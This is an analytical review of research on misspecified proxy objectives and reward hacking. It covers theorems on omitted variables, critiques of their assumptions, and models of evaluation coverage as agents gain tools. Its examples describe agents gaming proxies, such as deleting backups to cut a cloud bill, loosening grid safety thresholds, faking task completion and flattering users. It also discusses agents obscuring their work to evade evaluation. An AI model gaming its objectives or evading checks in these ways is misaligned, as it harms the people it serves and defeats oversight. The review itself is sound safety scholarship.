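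These two kinds of reach have different effects. In the powers-of-two example with floors at −5, true utility ends at 2. Doubling the budget from 128 to 256 raises it to 4, because the robot has more to put into the two variables in its proxy and the other two were already at their floors. Keeping the budget at 128 and lowering the floors to −15 reduces it to −18. When a proxy includes only one variable, extra resources with unchanged floors can never make the end state worse, although they can widen the gap between it and the best available state. Real permissions usually extend both kinds of reach. Permission to delete storage gives the office agent more ways to save and also puts the backups at risk.

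Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model lets the robot move to any feasible state. Another reviewer of the paper objected that this presupposes a machine able to carry out arbitrary tasks, which no system could do in 2020. An agent with narrow permissions still fits the model as a case with high floors, where Theorem 2 may guarantee nothing. Neth adds that other forces may also be changing the world, and that an optimizer with too little control could fail to ever minimize what its proxy omits. For example, an agent's deletions don't last if a colleague restores the backups each night.

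### Speed, chance and limited optimization

Both theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, and neither gives a rate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a robot that raises a named variable at a rate of ε while lowering an omitted one at a rate of 1/ε. With a small enough ε, the damage is almost immediate. Another robot could take a century to make the same change, and the theorems would apply equally to both. The difference matters to people who have to notice the damage and intervene, and the paper's remedies depend on it.

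The model also leaves out chance. The robot always reaches the states it aims for, and it always optimizes as far as it can. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) instead use an optimizer with adjustable power. It starts from a probability distribution over states and shifts probability towards states with high proxy scores. At zero power the distribution stays the same, and as power grows without limit the probability concentrates where the score is highest. One such optimizer, the Boltzmann optimizer, gives each state *s* a probability proportional to *p*(*s*)*e*^(λ*Û*(*s*)), where *p* is the starting distribution and λ is the power.

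In the cloud bill example, suppose that before any optimization the agent has a 90 percent chance of saving nothing, a 9.9 percent chance of saving $6,000 by removing waste, and a 0.1 percent chance of saving $7,000 by removing the waste and the backups. The proxy is the saving in thousands of dollars, and the director considers losing the backups as bad as losing $57,000.

| Power λ | Chance of losing the backups | Average saving ($ thousand) | Average true utility |
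|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.90 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 6.07 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 6.17 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 6.60 | −27.6 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 7.00 | −49.7 |

With moderate optimization power, the agent gets nearly all the savings and usually leaves the backups intact, because deleting them was unlikely to begin with and only strong optimization makes it likely. The point at which further optimization does harm depends on the starting distribution, which the 2020 model lacks. If the agent's ordinary habits made it even less likely to delete the backups, it could optimize harder before doing harm.

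Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that such a middle range exists under fairly general conditions. They penalize an agent for straying from a baseline policy, which leads to the same exponential formula, applied to policies instead of states. However little information a proxy may carry about the true reward, optimizing some proxy within that limit by some positive amount does better than the best uninformed behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It proves only that such a proxy and amount of optimization exist, so a designer who has already chosen a proxy can't use it to determine whether that proxy is one of the good ones or how much it can safely be optimized.

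Marklund and colleagues also consider agents with no such limit. In their example, an agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid that trick, but they argue that there are too many others to list. They prove that for a fully capable agent to stay above a chosen safety level, its proxy must carry at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the true reward. Here *p* is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. *D* grows as the safety level rises above what the agent would achieve by optimizing a random objective.

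They suggest that in practice the requirement could run to millions or billions of terabytes, but that figure depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety level is 0.5, a random objective yields 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than a large language model's training text. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other. An extension lets an agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. A person who learns that the director wanted backups kept in January can guess about February and about the customer database. To the extent that a trained model can do the same, the bound doesn't describe it.

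Theorem 2 covers every incomplete proxy in a world that meets its conditions, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that some catastrophic proxies can pass an alignment test. In their example of a railway junction with four possible settings, the agent values three exactly as people do but ranks the fourth, in which two trains collide, above them all. A test that tolerates disagreement on one setting in four would let that agent pass, but the proof does not show that training is likely to produce it. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training yields. Cross and colleagues consider one that favours simple objectives, but changing the programming language that defines "simple" can make the probability of any given objective as large or as small as one likes.

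## Does the guarantee survive criticism of its assumptions?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarize their second theorem as a guarantee that, under its conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy from any starting state "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off". The principal is the person the agent works for. Neth accepts the proof but argues that compactness, the condition on trade-offs, is a poor guide to when proxy failure happens, because optimization can leave a world that meets the condition better off and can harm one that doesn't.

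### When the floor prevents the harm

Neth's two-variable world, where 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, satisfies compactness. Yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) and maximizes *x* raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25, because *y* can't fall below zero.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which guarantees a loss only when a floor is low enough, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state. But it means that compactness alone isn't enough to predict harm. For a start at (2, 2), the break-even floor is about −0.26. Compactness holds on both sides of that value, but the agent improves the world if the floor is slightly higher and damages it if the floor is slightly lower.

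The word "arbitrarily" can mislead for a similar reason. In any one world, each variable has a fixed floor. True utility rises with every variable, so it can't fall below its value with every variable at its floor, and this limits the possible loss. The loss in Theorem 2 has no limit only because the theorem compares worlds with lower and lower floors.

### When utility has a worst case

The compactness assumption also excludes every true utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose utility can never fall below 0. Then the set of feasible states with utility of at least 0 includes every feasible state. That set isn't compact, because a variable can decrease without limit while the state remains feasible.

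Neth illustrates the problem by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)), which keeps the same ranking of states but limits utility to values between 0 and 1. An agent that starts at (3, 3) and maximizes *x* moves to the same corner as before, and true utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986. Compactness now fails, even though the world, the agent and the order of preference are unchanged. Some philosophers also have independent reasons to want limits on utility, since unlimited utility causes problems for choices under uncertainty.

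The objection is right about compactness, but it weakens the theorem less than it may seem to. A theorem about unlimited loss has to exclude functions that make unlimited loss impossible. The relevant half of the proof also works for one level of utility at a time. In the squeezed world, the feasible states with a utility of at least 0.5 are those where *x* + *y* is at least 0, and these form a compact set. So if the floor for *y* is below about −4.32, the agent is still guaranteed to end in a state with a utility below 0.5.

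### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted variable is above its floor. By Theorem 1, all the omitted variables are at their floors once the agent has finished, so under Minimal Balance the final state can't be one of the best. Neth argues heuristically for the condition by comparing the variables to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a reasonable settlement would not leave all the others with nothing.

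Minimal Balance is plausible whenever some omitted variable is worth spending resources on. It fails in the earlier case where true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*, because the best state has *x* at zero. It depends only on which states are best, so compressing the utility scale doesn't affect it. But it implies only that the agent falls short of an ideal. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies the condition, and the agent still improves it.

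Actual Balance instead compares the outcome with the present. It requires that some omitted variable is now above its floor, and that the present state is better than every feasible state with that variable at its floor. By Theorem 1, the agent's final state has that variable at its floor, so true utility ends below its starting level. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might gain overall by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

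He also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the best feasible true utility minus the agent's final true utility. Actual proxy loss is the starting true utility minus the final one, so a negative figure is a gain. The two-variable world gives these results:

| Start | Floor of *y* | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
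| (2, 2) | 0 | 2.40 | −0.25 | Holds | Fails |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2.40 | 1.75 | Holds | Holds |
| (2, 2) | −2 | 4.34 | 1.70 | Holds | Holds |

Ideal proxy loss is the most that anyone should give up to find out their true utility and optimize that instead of the proxy.

In the cloud example, Actual Balance holds if the director would rather keep today's $40,000 bill and the backups than have any feasible arrangement without backups. That preference is believable, since the agent can save at most $40,000 a month and losing the customer database might close the company. A similar preference for keeping old log files is much less believable. The condition is also demanding, because "every feasible state" includes those where everything else is as good as it could be. If the budget in Neth's world grew from 20 to 70, an agent starting from (3, 3) could drive *y* to zero and still finish with a true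 utility of 6.11, slightly better than the 6 it started with. Extra resources can therefore make Actual Balance fail, and a lower floor can make it hold, as the table shows.

One could object that Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is supposed to prove, since the conclusion follows from Theorem 1 once someone judges that having no backups would be worse than the present. But the director can make that judgement without knowing anything about how the agent works, which isn't true of compactness. Neither condition indicates how soon the harm would come.

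### Is naming every variable enough?

So far the proxy has left something out. A designer might instead use a tradeoff proxy, or what Neth calls a correlated proxy, a measure that tends to change with what people value. For the cloud account, the number of running servers would be a correlated proxy, since the bill usually falls when that number does.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) apply the same test to omissions and wrong weights. They call a proxy hackable if one policy, or way of behaving, can score higher than another on the proxy but have a lower true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the three rooms matter equally, a proxy that omits only the kitchen is not hackable, but one that omits both the bedroom and the kitchen is, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning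 the other two rooms.

A proxy with the wrong weights can also pass or fail, depending on the true values. A proxy that counts each room as 1 passes if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It fails if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy ranks it below them.

Almost no proxy passes once the robot may act at random. For example, the proxy that omits only the kitchen fails. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but has a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such random policies are allowed, a proxy passes only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true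 reward is constant.

This is a very strict test, as they acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if some improvement in its score could make things worse, whether or not an agent would end up there. Suppose a proxy counts each of three rooms as 1, and a robot has time to clean the whole house. The robot will clean all three rooms, which is the best possible result even when the proxy is hackable, because the rooms don't compete for the robot's time.

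Cross and colleagues study agents that optimize fully in a world with limited resources. Their tradeoff proxies are continuous and increase with every variable that people value. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if average true utility ends at or below a level η as optimization power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the type of optimizer. Whether such a proxy exists depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no variable can rise unless another falls. If the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

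One half of the proof relies on the fact that a proxy that increases with every variable must reach its highest score on the frontier. If every frontier state is better than η, the agent therefore can't end at or below η. For the other half, Cross and colleagues choose a bad frontier state and construct a proxy that scores highest there. They bend the proxy's contours, the surfaces that join states with equal scores, until the highest contour that reaches the feasible set touches it only at that state.

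Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on meal numbers and customer satisfaction, and its training has made it value both. Buying cheaper ingredients lets it make more meals but leaves customers less satisfied. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, yet some proxy that gives credit for satisfaction still has its highest score there.

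A calculation in Neth's world shows how wrong the weights have to be. Suppose *y* cannot fall below −10, true utility is still *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* + *wy*. The proxy matches true utility when *w* is 1 and omits *y* when *w* is 0.

| Weight *w* on *y* | Final *x* | Final *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
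| 0.01 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| 0.001 | 4.32 | −5.65 | −1.32 |
| 0 | 4.32 | −10.00 | −5.68 |

Undervaluing *y* tenfold lowers true utility by 1.6 units, and omitting it lowers utility by 12.3. If the floor dropped to −100, omitting *y* would be far worse, and the other rows wouldn't change. In this example, even a badly wrong weight gives some protection that omission does not.

The protection comes from the curved limit, along which each further cut to *y* yields less additional *x*. Cross and colleagues mention a case in which people value 2*a* + *b* and the agent values *a* + 2*b*. If the limit is the straight line *a* + *b* ≤ 10 and neither variable can fall below zero, the agent drives *a* to zero, and true utility is 10 instead of the maximum of 20. A proxy that omitted *a* would have the same result, so naming every variable is not always enough. However, a tradeoff proxy can produce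 the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, such as a tilted rhombus.

### When the proxy is wrong about very few states

A proxy can also match true utility almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two switches have four possible combined settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a collision, 0. The agent gives the first three the same ratings as people do but rates the collision 1.

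They prove that one such error is enough for catastrophe in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. A test that limits the share of wrongly rated states must therefore allow no errors at all to exclude every catastrophic proxy. Ruling out every error quickly becomes impractical, because a world with *n* two-way switches has 2^*n* states, which is 1,024 for ten switches and more than a billion for thirty. If one state in that billion is wrongly rated, a random check of a million states has about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

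The result is less severe when people rate some states as perfect. If the proxy also gives one of those states the top rating, an optimizer could choose it instead of the collision. A proxy that is certain to be catastrophic must therefore misrate every perfect state as well as the collision. With *k* perfect states, that means at least *k* + 1 errors, provided people's ratings include at least three different values.

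In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough. Here Cross and colleagues represent a state as a point in a cube of any number of dimensions, with continuous ratings that run from 0 to 1. The test requires the agent's rating to be within α of the human rating, except with a probability below β when someone samples states at random. They show how to build a catastrophic proxy that passes for any positive α and β:

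1. Start with the human ratings and trim the very highest and lowest by less than α, which the test can't detect.
2. Find a state that people rate 0, and raise the agent's rating in a small ball around it, so that it climbs to a spike of exactly 1 at the centre.
3. Add a similar downward spike somewhere else, so that the ratings still cover the full range from 0 to 1.
4. Shrink both balls until the chance of sampling a state inside them is below β.

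The agent now rates the centre of the upward spike above every other state, and it is one of the worst states for people. In high dimensions, the spike doesn't have to be narrow to take up only a tiny part of the space. A ball with a radius of 0.1 fills less than a billionth of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

Cross and colleagues concede a lot when they call the proxy in this existence proof "not particularly natural" and say they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. If a system has learned to rate thousands of train collisions at 0, something specific would have to cause it to rate one of them at 1. A railway engineer would also test collisions deliberately instead of sampling settings at random.

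An agent with limited optimization power might also miss the spike. Suppose good states that the agent rates 0.95 make up one percent of the world, and a spike rated 1 makes up a billionth. Under the Boltzmann formula from the previous section, the spike becomes as likely as the good states only when the power λ reaches about 320. At a power of 100, it is still tens of thousands of times less likely. The proofs are a good reason not to treat a high pass rate as a guarantee, but they don't show how large the danger is.

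### When the proxy only correlates with what matters

Correlated proxies give some evidence of what happens to objectives that people might actually choose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as normal human driving. A proxy is correlated if its reward has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

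This is broader than Amodei and colleagues' use of the term, since the agent doesn't have to fake anything. Requiring correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Comparing with the base policy means a merely mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. It also closely resembles Neth's actual proxy loss, with ordinary behaviour in place of the starting state.

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars merge with human traffic. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which goes along with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The cars optimized for average speed block the on-ramp, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

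Laidlaw and colleagues found that true reward fell in all five environments they tried. The proxies in these environments have different kinds of error. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political damage some decisions cause, so it is a subset proxy as well as a correlated one. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes stands in a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered, an example of faking. The categories overlap because "correlated" describes how a proxy behaves under ordinary conditions, while "subset" and "tradeoff" describe what is wrong with it.

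They also prove how much protection the correlation gives. Let *G* be the optimized policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and *Ĝ* its gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

*G* ≥ (*Ĝ* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*,

where χ² measures how far the optimized policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. If *r* is 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a real improvement only when χ² is below about 2.8. If *r* is 0.5, the limit is about 1.3. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the blocking policy is far outside any such limit and the correlation guarantees nothing about it.

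Neth suggests that Theorem 1 can explain why these correlations disappear. Ordinary behaviour keeps the omitted variables away from their floors, and optimization pushes them down to those floors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a statistical explanation that doesn't require any omitted variables. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, which is roughly how common very large errors are. If large errors are common enough, the highest scores come mainly from errors rather than real success, and further optimization may be useless for the goal or harmful to it.

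In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the errors in a real objective are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. This is an argument about what designers can rule out, not a measured rate of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that a useful correlation doesn't make a proxy safe to maximize, but that not every proxy becomes harmful.

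The experiments fit the cautious position better. The five falls that Laidlaw and colleagues report don't show how often such falls happen, because they took several of the environments from earlier research on reward hacking. In that research, Pan and colleagues tried hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five, according to Skalse and colleagues. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that, across a wide range of environments and rewards, true performance "often" declines past some point of optimization.

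### What remains of the 2020 guarantee

Theorem 1 survives these criticisms. In its model, if an agent fully optimizes a proxy that omits some variables, and the world settles down, those variables fall to their floors. Theorem 2 is also correct, but it shows only how bad things could become if the floors were low enough, not that optimizing an incomplete objective makes any particular world worse. Neth's Actual Balance is a better condition for showing that, and it supports the more modest claim that full optimization leaves people worse off than they are now if it can exhaust some omitted variable whose loss no feasible gain elsewhere would make up for.

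Leaving a variable out of an objective is one form of a wider problem. A wrong weight can do the same damage when the limit on resources is linear, and so can a single wrong rating when everything else is right. The information bound that Marklund and colleagues prove doesn't refer to variables, and it covers objectives learned from data as well as those written by hand.

But omission differs from the other errors in two ways. First, Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that leaves something out, whereas a catastrophic tradeoff proxy requires particular weights and a catastrophic spike requires a particular mistake. Second, when the agent gains the means to push an omitted variable lower, nothing in the objective discourages it from doing so.

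## Do more tools and more capability leave more of the world outside the objective?

Wider reach would add no omitted variables if the objective were expanded with each new permission to cover everything that permission lets the agent affect. The theorems so far can't rule this out, because they take the list of omitted variables as given.

Two papers from 2026 try to show that objectives can't keep up as agents gain tools and capability. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang argue that new tools create more to check than anyone has the resources to check. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective for a very capable agent would have to carry an impractical amount of information.

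### Effort that follows the checks

Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has *N* variables, and *N* is at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only *K* of them, where *K* is smaller than *N*.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort, *B*, to divide among the variables.
5. With *T* tools, *N* is at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

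True utility is a weighted sum of the variables, with a weight *w*ᵢ on variable *i*. More effort on a variable improves it, but at a diminishing rate. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a similar sum with different weights:

- λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for a checked variable
- (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for an unchecked variable

Here *r*ᵢ is the weight that the evaluation puts on variable *i*, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the "alignment gap". As λ goes from 0 to 1, the agent goes from pursuing what people want, even where nobody checks, to pursuing only what the evaluation checks. Developers could estimate λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. This agent pursues the evaluated objective less exclusively than the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because it has learned to put some weight on true utility during training.

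Under Proposition 1, the agent puts less effort into the unchecked variables than would maximize true utility, so true utility is lower than it could be. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight for each variable. This ratio is 1 − λ for an unchecked variable and higher by λ*r*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ for a checked one. If all the ratios were equal, the agent would divide its effort as people want, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the division. But the checked variables have higher ratios and the budget is fixed, so the agent shifts effort to them from the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher does with tested subjects. Like Neth's ideal proxy loss, the proposition concerns a shortfall from the best possible result, and it doesn't show that anyone is worse off than before.

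The paper has no numerical example, so this one is calculated independently from its formulas. Suppose 20 variables each have a true weight of 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers 10 of them and also gives each a weight of 1. The agent has 20 units of effort, and λ is 0.5. True utility is highest, at 20, when the agent spends one unit on each variable. But the agent gives the evaluated variables a weight of 1 and the others 0.5, so it spends 1.6 units on each evaluated variable and 0.4 on each of the others. True utility is then 18.97, about 5 percent below the maximum.

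Wang and Huang call the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight the distortion index. They propose computing it before deployment, which is possible because developers can calculate how much a reward model's score changes with each variable. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a pleasing answer from a correct one, the reward model will overvalue user satisfaction, and the index will predict that the agent will flatter users.

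The index is useful for ranking variables that matter equally, but the paper is wrong to claim that the agent puts too little effort into any checked variable whose index is below 1. If the reward weight in the example were 0.9 instead of 1, the checked variables would have an index of 0.95, but the agent would still put 1.57 units of effort into each, more than the ideal of 1. It would put too much effort into these underweighted variables because the unchecked ones have an even lower index of 0.5.

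### More tools than checks

The fifth axiom extends the argument to tools. Each tool adds at least one quality variable, whether the agent uses it correctly, and each pair of interacting tools adds at least one more. For example, an office agent that reads usage records with one tool and deletes servers with another has to match each record to the right server, and it can get this wrong even if it uses both tools competently.

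Suppose one in five pairs of tools interacts, so α is 0.2. With 10 tools there are 45 pairs, 9 interactions and at least 19 variables. With 100 tools there are 4,950 pairs, 990 interactions and at least 1,090 variables. If the developer adds one check per tool, coverage is at most 53 percent with 10 tools and 9 percent with 100. More generally, coverage tends to zero if spending on checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools (Proposition 2).

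Wang and Huang expect spending to grow more slowly because connecting each new tool takes about the same amount of work, while testing it against every existing tool takes more work each time. Testing every pair of tools would therefore require spending proportional to *T*², and they know of no deployed system whose developers spend that much.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that α stays the same as the number of tools grows. A tool for resizing images may never interact with one for signing contracts. If each tool interacts with only four others, 100 tools have 200 interactions and 300 variables. One check per tool then covers a third of the variables, whether there are 100 tools or 1,000. The axiom rules out tools that don't interact at all, but it doesn't imply that the share of interacting pairs stays constant as tools are added.

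Testing every pair may also take fewer tests than there are pairs. NIST, the US government's standards institute, promotes combinatorial testing, in which each test sets many parameters at once and so covers many pairs. The number of tests needed to cover every pair grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Going from 10 parameters to 100 roughly doubles the tests, although it multiplies the pairs by 110. NIST also reports that most software failures each result from just one or two parameters, which supports the focus on pairs.

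This reduces the computing time needed to run the tests but doesn't make the results easier to judge. Someone still has to recognize that the agent matched a record to the wrong server. Also, testers of ordinary software set the parameters themselves, whereas an agent chooses which tools to combine and in what order. Quadratic growth is therefore a reasonable guess for the amount of human judgement needed, but it is a poor estimate of computing time.

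### Does lower coverage make the outcome worse?

Proposition 2 also states that, with enough tools, distortion will exceed that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. The proof relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, for which it cites Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 shows only that some distortion exists whenever the evaluation covers some variables and not others.

If nobody checks anything, the agent's weight on every variable is (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ. These weights are proportional to the true ones, so the agent divides its effort perfectly. It also does so under full coverage with the right weights. The loss must therefore rise and then fall as coverage drops from 100 percent to zero.

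In the example above, the loss was about 5 percent with 10 checks and 20 variables. With 1,000 variables, 1,000 units of effort and the same 10 checks, the loss is about 0.5 percent. The 10 checked variables can't draw much effort from the other 990, which each get 0.97 units instead of the ideal 1. The absolute shortfall grows from 1.0 to 4.8, but the best achievable total grows from 20 to 1,000.

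We can apply the same calculation to the tool counts, with α at 0.2, one check per tool and a budget equal to the number of variables. In the last column, the reward weight on each check rises in proportion to the number of variables per check.

| Tools | Variables | Coverage | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 0.9 | Loss, λ = 0.5, rising reward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5.0% | 21.3% | 9.6% |
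| 20 | 58 | 34% | 5.7% | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| 50 | 295 | 17% | 4.8% | 40.1% | 33.0% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3.3% | 42.5% | 46.4% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 22.6% | 80.4% |

When λ is 0.5 and the reward weight is constant, the loss never exceeds 5.7 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that hacking severity grows "without bound". An agent with λ at 0.9 fits that statement much better, because its loss doubles between 10 and 100 tools and falls only at tool counts that few agents have. The more an agent optimizes for the checks alone, the lower coverage has to go before the loss starts to shrink.

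The claim also holds without that reversal if the evaluation creates stronger incentives as the task grows. This could happen if a developer tries to reflect the whole value of a larger task in a few measured results. In the example, the percentage loss shrinks toward zero unless the reward weight on each check grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of variables per check. Wang and Huang don't assume this growth, so their theorem needs a further premise about how people set rewards.

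Adding checks can therefore do harm. With 1,000 variables and λ at 0.5, going from 10 checks to 300 raises the loss from 0.5 percent to 5.7 percent, because the agent now has 300 measured variables to favour over the other 700. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner faces a similar choice and does best by offering the builder no bonus for speed.

### Can a single score cover every variable?

A developer might avoid counting checks by having one reward model read everything the agent did and give it an overall score. Wang and Huang reply that this score is only one dimension of feedback, so *K* is 1 however sophisticated the reward model is. With *N* variables, the evaluation would control only 1/*N* of the quality space.

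This confuses the number of outputs with the number of variables that affect them. A bill is one number, but it depends on every server, database and backup. If the score were *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₁₀₀₀ and people valued the 1,000 variables equally, an agent that maximized the score would divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang point out that the score doesn't constrain changes at right angles to the direction in which the score rises fastest. But if true utility also rises fastest in that direction, small changes at right angles to it don't affect true utility either.

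The paper's own distortion index depends on one output being able to cover several variables. To compute the index, a developer takes a reward model that outputs one score and calculates a separate weight for each variable. If one output could cover only one variable, there would be only one weight to calculate.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of single scores that it calls compression. An evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, and a valid proof may score no higher than a fabricated one. True utility also gives many different states the same value, so equal scores are a problem only where people would prefer one outcome to another. Whether an evaluator gives equal scores in those cases depends on what it can observe. A reward model that reads the agent's final report but doesn't check the storage account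 will give the same report the same score whether or not the backups still exist.

### Checks drawn at random

Low coverage also matters less if nobody can predict which variables the evaluation will cover. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study this for companies that train models to do well on public benchmarks. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks can't reliably reward work on anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random and keeps the draw secret, the developer does best by improving on every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems.

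If an agent has 1,000 equally important variables and each evaluation checks one at random, every variable has the same expected weight in the reward. These weights are proportional to the true ones, so the distortion described in Proposition 1 doesn't arise, even though each evaluation covers only 0.1 percent of the variables. This works only if the agent can't tell in advance which variable will be checked.

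Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Truong and colleagues show that the developer's shortfall after *t* rounds of *k* tasks is at most 4*R* × *kt*/(*kt* + *F*), where *F* is the number of tasks that exist and *R* is the largest possible difference in score on any task. The shortfall can never exceed *R*, so the bound is informative only while *kt* is below a third of *F*. With 1,000 tasks and 10 drawn each week, that is the first 33 weeks. Random draws also don't help with tasks that neither side has thought of.

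Random checks can also measure how well an agent meets a very large set of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat each requirement as a loss with an acceptable limit and ask whether success on the requirements used in training extends to the rest. By their first theorem, an evaluator must sample 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, that is 3,506 requirements with 10 examples each. The sample size is the same whether the full set has 5,000 requirements or 5 billion.

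The theorem is a strong reply to the idea that evaluation becomes hopeless as variables multiply, but it concerns an average. If the agent badly violates one requirement in a million, the average hardly changes, and a sample of 3,506 requirements will almost certainly miss the violation. Someone also has to be able to sample from the full set of requirements, and a variable that nobody thought to write down isn't in that set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list the choice of faithful requirements as an open problem.

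### A prediction and two conjectures

Wang and Huang propose testing their theory by giving one model tool sets of different sizes and measuring the quality of its work on variables that the evaluation doesn't cover. They predict lower quality when the model has more tools.

A fall in quality wouldn't by itself confirm the theory. If the agent in the earlier example kept its 20 units of effort while the number of variables rose from 20 to 1,000, its effort on each unchecked variable would drop from 0.4 to 0.019. But the ideal amount would also drop, from 1 to 0.02, so the agent would be closer to the ideal than before. The experiment needs to compare unchecked variables with checked ones, or with the same model's work under a fuller evaluation. It also has to measure neglect rather than cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents a shell and other tools, but it measures how they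 exploit weaknesses in the grading, which is a form of faking.

The two conjectures concern an agent that can weaken its own evaluation. Wang and Huang assume that more capable agents produce work that is harder to judge, so effective coverage never rises with the effort budget *B*. They conjecture that the agent puts all its effort into the work below some threshold, and above it spends some of that effort making its output harder to assess. They also conjecture that people may then be worse off with a more capable agent, which they call a capability trap. They present this as an economic version of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

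The reasoning is that extra work brings diminishing returns, while the gain from confusing the evaluator grows with capability. But that growth is an assumption, and they acknowledge they haven't shown in general that the agent switches only once. Developers can also use more capable models as evaluators, so coverage might rise along with the agent's capability.

### How much must a safe objective specify?

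In Marklund and colleagues' model, which leaves out tools and checks, an outcome is a complete record of what happens after deployment, and the true reward depends only on that outcome. The designer first sets a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

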